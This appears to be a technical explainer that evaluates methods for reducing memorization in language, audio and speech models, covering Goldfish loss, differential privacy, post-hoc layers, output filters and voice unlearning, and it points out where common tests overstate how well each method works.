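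A test that requires a long exact match can overstate how well Goldfish loss prevents memorization. The model may have memorized all of a passage except the tokens the loss skipped, and one wrong token fails the test. If the loss skips 2% of tokens at random, only about one 500-token stretch in 24,000 contains no skipped tokens, compared with 36% of 50-token stretches. A better test tries 50-token continuations from many starting points and supplies the correct token wherever the model goes wrong, to see whether it resumes the passage.

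Near-duplicates may weaken this remedy too, because changing one word in a passage changes which of the following tokens the loss skips. A model that trains on several versions may eventually learn the whole passage.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training item can affect the finished model. For every possible set of outcomes of training, it requires that

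P(outcome, trained with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, trained without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. To achieve this, a training program caps how much each example can change the weights in one step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

*VaultGemma* guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, training on an item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4 and add at most δ. The same limit applies to the probability of generating a passage, averaged over the random choices made in training. If that average is 10⁻²⁰ without the passage in the training data, training on it once can raise the average to at most about one in nine billion, a figure too low for any test based on sampling to establish.

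However, the guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats each repeat as a separate sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard calculation, seven copies raise the multiplier from 7.4 to about 1.2 million and the allowance to about one in 50,000. With 13 copies, the allowance exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. It therefore gives no meaningful protection to a famous paragraph that appears on hundreds of websites, though the noise may still make the paragraph harder to memorize.

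Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples and detected no memorization, but the samples included few such paragraphs. VaultGemma's small size may also have contributed to the result. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* shows that the 1-billion-parameter model, which is the same size as VaultGemma, memorized less than the larger Gemma 3 models.

The cost in quality is large.

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
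|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team says its model performs roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap is widest on trivia, which requires a model to remember specific facts.

A model trained this way may also invent more claims. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data. The researchers asked it to write articles with the same titles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. For articles about AI, the real article supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The first drop could be due to chance, but human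 raters also found a drop. In the more accurate articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% with an ε of 16.

In a similar test on science articles, the privately trained models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model, even though the articles they generated were less accurate. A developer who checked only perplexity would conclude that private training had not made the models worse.

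The label "differentially private" can also mislead if the developer used differential privacy only for fine-tuning. A test on the fine-tuning data may then find no copies, while the weights still hold passages from the initial training data.

### Adding a layer after training

Retraining a finished model that copies its training data may cost too much. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) instead added a layer just before the step that turns the model's internal representation of the text into token probabilities. The layer compresses that representation, and its training adds noise and penalizes it for passing on too much detail. This is meant to keep general knowledge of language while removing exact passages. Only the new layer is trained, so the original weights stay the same.

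The researchers counted overlapping passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.001. They also tested an ordinary added layer with no compression. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Book | Original model | Ordinary added layer | Compressing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
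| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The ordinary layer alone removed two-thirds of the *Animal Farm* passages, so compression accounts for only part of the effect. Both layers were trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the model worse at predicting fiction in general. Running the same test on novels that weren't in the training data would show how much of the effect came from this.

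The size of the improvement also depends on the prompt. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, the researchers split 100-token passages at different points.

| Opening and continuation | Original model | Compressing layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 tokens | 15 | 1 | 93% |
| 60 and 40 tokens | 65 | 18 | 72% |
| 80 and 20 tokens | 320 | 163 | 49% |

With greedy decoding and a 50-token opening, the count fell from 2 to 0, which would look like complete success. Given longer openings, the model can still continue many passages, although it may be able to guess some of the 20-token continuations.

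Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, but it fell almost as far, to 60.0, with the ordinary layer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, lost only 0.2 points. Both models generated text 9–10% more slowly.

El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced extraction without removing anything from the original weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove the added layer, so a test of an open model should include a run without it. The test should also include the base model when instruction training may be hiding memorized text.

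### Steering away during sampling

A diffusion model builds its output over many steps, so a program can check for copying along the way and change course. Messina and colleagues tried this on Stable Audio Open, using the 60 descriptions they had chosen as likely to trigger copying. At each step, their program estimated the finished clip and found the closest training recording by CLAP similarity. If the similarity was above a limit of between 0.4 and 0.5, the program made three corrections:

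- It reduced the influence of the user's prompt.
- It steered away from the closest recording's caption.
- It pushed the clip's embedding away from that recording's embedding.

Average CLAP similarity to the training recordings fell from 0.69 to 0.40, and the third correction alone lowered it to 0.41. But the program was designed to lower CLAP similarity, so the drop mainly shows that the steering worked. CLAP also missed nearly all the confirmed copies in the MixAudio study. Similarity measured with embeddings from MERT, a network trained on music, fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Without the MERT similarity of unrelated recordings for comparison, nobody can tell whether 0.89 still indicates copying.

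The clips also matched their prompts less well, with CLAP similarity falling from 0.32 to 0.14. Some of the apparent success may come from this weaker match, because a generator whose output was unrelated to the prompt would also stop reproducing the recording that the prompt describes. The Fréchet Audio Distance did not reflect this decline and even improved, from 0.17 to 0.15 with CLAP embeddings and from 4.27 to 2.57 with MERT. The researchers suggest that steering made the clips more varied and so closer to the varied reference set.

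This remedy needs access to the training recordings every time the model generates a clip. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so it offers no protection if someone runs the model without the steering program.

### Filtering the output

An output filter compares an answer with a store of protected or training text, and blocks or rewrites the answer if it finds a match. It can stop a known passage immediately, without retraining the model. But it can also block legitimate quotations, laws and software licences, so a developer should measure how often it interferes with ordinary requests.

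If a filter blocks every 50-token exact match, a test for such matches will find no copying, whatever the model has memorized. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that a filter that blocks every exact copy still lets through copies with small changes, and that users can get around it by asking for a different style. Song lyrics with a few garbled words could pass such a filter and still count as a reproduction under the Munich court's reasoning.

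The tester should run tests for near-exact copies with the filter on, to see what users would receive, and repeat them with the filter off, to see what the model can still produce. A tester who can only access the product from outside may be unable to turn the filter off.

### Removing a person's voice

Deleting a narrator's recordings and retraining a speech model does not stop it from imitating the narrator, because a user can supply a new clip for it to copy. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to imitate ten chosen speakers. They used VoiceBox, which copies a voice from a three-second clip, and trained it on 50,000 hours of English speech.

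Teacher-guided unlearning starts with two copies of the model. One, the teacher, stays fixed and receives only the text, so it reads the sentence in a random voice. The other, the student, receives the same text and a clip of a removed speaker, and learns to produce what the teacher produced. For all other speakers, the student trains as usual, so it continues to imitate their voices.

| Version | Similarity to removed speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors for removed speakers |
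|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Trained to differ from the original for those speakers | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Similarity is the standard speaker-similarity score. For real recordings, it averaged 0.66 between two clips of the same person and 0.09 between clips of different people. Half of the pairs of different people scored between 0.02 and 0.17, so after unlearning, the model's speech for the removed speakers resembled them about as little as a different person's voice would. The model in the third row also scored low, but largely because it had stopped producing intelligible speech for the removed speakers, so similarity is not enough by itself.

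The retrained model is the most informative comparison for memorization. It was trained without the ten speakers, yet its similarity to them was only 0.021 lower than the original's, so nearly all of the resemblance came from the clip in the prompt. Teacher-guided unlearning mostly removed an ability to imitate, and its low similarity score does not show whether the weights still hold traces of the recordings. A membership inference test for speakers would check for those traces more directly.

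Kim and colleagues also wanted the replacement voice to vary, since a fixed disguise, such as a constant shift in pitch, would be easy to reverse. They measured this with a score called spk-ZRF:

spk-ZRF = 1 − average difference between the student's voice and the teacher's random voice

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two speaker embeddings after they are converted into probability distributions, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the student's voices are as random as the teacher's. For the removed speakers, the score rose from 0.846 to 0.871. But the original model scored 0.846 while imitating those speakers closely, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the model has stopped imitating them. One likely reason is that two random voices differ from each other about as much as a random voice differs from the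 removed speaker's.

Listeners rated the unlearned model's speech for removed speakers 0.45 points below the original model's on a scale from −3 to 3, but they heard almost no difference for other speakers. Unlearning also made the model's voices slightly less varied when it received no clip.

The researchers then tried to undo the unlearning. Further training on 15 minutes of speech from each removed speaker raised similarity to 0.735, above its original level, but the model became poor at imitating anyone else. With one minute per speaker, similarity stayed at 0.162. They regard the 15-minute result as building a new model of those ten voices rather than recovering the old one, though the distinction may not matter much to a person whose voice returns.

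The method may not transfer easily to other models. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied it to F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity to removed speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, and similarity to other speakers had also fallen, from 0.678 to 0.549. The paper's own method needs no retraining. While the model is speaking, the method finds the direction in which a removed speaker's internal representation differs from the average of 30 other speakers, then subtracts 1.2 times the part of the representation in that direction. This lowered similarity to removed speakers to 0.477, and it worked about as well for people not in the training data. Both results are still far above the 0.09 for different people in the VoiceBox study. Since the second method doesn't change the weights, anyone who has them can switch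 it off.

### From one voice to a hundred

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested longer removal lists, with 1, 15 and 100 speakers. They trained StyleTTS2, another model that imitates the voice in a clip, to use the voice of someone not on the list when given a removed speaker's clip. They also penalized some versions for sounding like the removed speaker.

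They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the model imitates a randomly chosen clip of a retained speaker more closely than one of a removed speaker. The best retrained model scored 0.95 with one speaker removed, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. Removing one speaker also raised the word error rate for that speaker from 2.7% to 7.9%.

Voices from the training data were harder to suppress than unseen ones. For unseen speakers, the best scores were 0.99 with one speaker and 0.81 with 15. The single-speaker comparison is weak evidence because it involves only one person of each kind, and the untreated model already scored higher for the unseen speaker (0.59) than for the one from the training data (0.47). The 15-speaker comparison is stronger evidence because the untreated model scored slightly lower for the unseen group.

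A model could also stop imitating one removed speaker and start sounding like another removed speaker. To check for this, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared each generated clip with everyone else on the removal list. They computed the average and highest similarity for each clip, then reported the mean of each measure over all clips. They also tested a perfect filter, which identifies removed speakers' clips without error and replaces them with clips of retained speakers.

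| Speakers on the list | Version | AUC | Average similarity to the others | Highest similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Original | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 15 | Perfect filter | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 15 | Best retrained model | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 100 | Original | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Perfect filter | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Best retrained model | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

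The recognizer's default threshold for matching two voices is 0.86. All the averages are below it but all the highest scores are above it, so a tester who reported only the average would miss that a typical clip resembles someone on the list. The researchers conclude that worst-case identity leakage remains unsolved.

The perfect filter casts doubt on that conclusion, because its highest similarity is just as high even though its output imitates people who are not on the list. With 14 or 99 other people to compare against, almost any voice will apparently resemble one of them by this recognizer's standard. This is the same problem as the "phantom leakage" in synthetic faces. Even with only one person on the list, a simple filter that used the 0.86 threshold lowered average similarity for retained speakers from 0.87 to 0.63, which suggests that it wrongly matched most of them to the removed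 speaker and swapped their clips.

The worst-case score is still worth reporting, but it needs a control, such as the highest similarity between the people on the list and real speakers who are not on it. It also needs a separate figure for individual clips, because averaging the highest scores over all clips can hide a few very close imitations.

### Training on disguised voices

Another approach is to disguise every voice before training, so that the model is trained on none of the real ones. This covers everyone in the collection without a list of speakers to remove. But the finished model can still imitate a narrator if a user supplies a clip of their voice, and speaker unlearning is meant to remove that ability.

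In *Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Training with Speaker Anonymized Data*, Huang, Wu and Toda (2024) disguised the voices in the VCTK recordings in five ways and trained a speech model on each version. Listeners judged on a scale from 1 to 4 whether two clips came from the same person.

| Training voices | Disguised voice sounds like the original speaker (1–4) | Naturalness of the trained model (1–5) | Trained model's similarity to new speakers (1–4) |
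|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | Not applicable | 3.82 | 2.59 |
| Shifted in pitch | 2.39 | 3.13 | 2.41 |
| Replaced by artificial voices | 1.28 | 3.42 | 1.85 |

Artificial voices disguised the speakers better than pitch shifting and produced more natural speech, but the model became worse at imitating new speakers. Pitch shifting preserved more of that ability but disguised the speakers much less. A speaker-recognition network had an error rate of 5% on the shifted voices and 40% on the artificial ones, where guessing would give 50%.

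Software that disguises voices can also do well on a recognition test without being useful. If it gave everyone the same voice, the network could identify speakers only by chance, but the speech model would learn just one voice. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how distinct the voices remain from one another. They do not set a threshold for how dissimilar a voice must be to count as anonymous. Two of the five methods would pass with a limit of 1.5 on the listeners' scale, and all five would pass with a limit of 2.5.

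A test can also report a failure when a speaker's voice has been successfully disguised. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) transcribed audiobook recordings and had a speech model read the transcripts aloud, which removed every trace of the original voices. An attacker could still identify speakers from what they said. A test of the voice alone should have every speaker read the same sentences.

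### Average and worst case: an invented example

Suppose six people have asked a developer to remove their voices, and the developer is choosing between two treated models. A tester gives each model a clip of one person's voice and compares the output with the voices of the other five.

| Model | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Emma | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
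| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Model A has the better average but may have given the sixth speaker Emma's voice. Model B's output is only moderately similar to each of the five speakers. To interpret the highest scores, the tester compares recordings of 200 unrelated people with the same five speakers. If only two of the 200 have a highest similarity of 0.95 or more, model A's result is strong evidence of a problem. If 120 of them do, a score of 0.95 is common with this recognizer, and the tester needs a better recognizer before choosing between the models.
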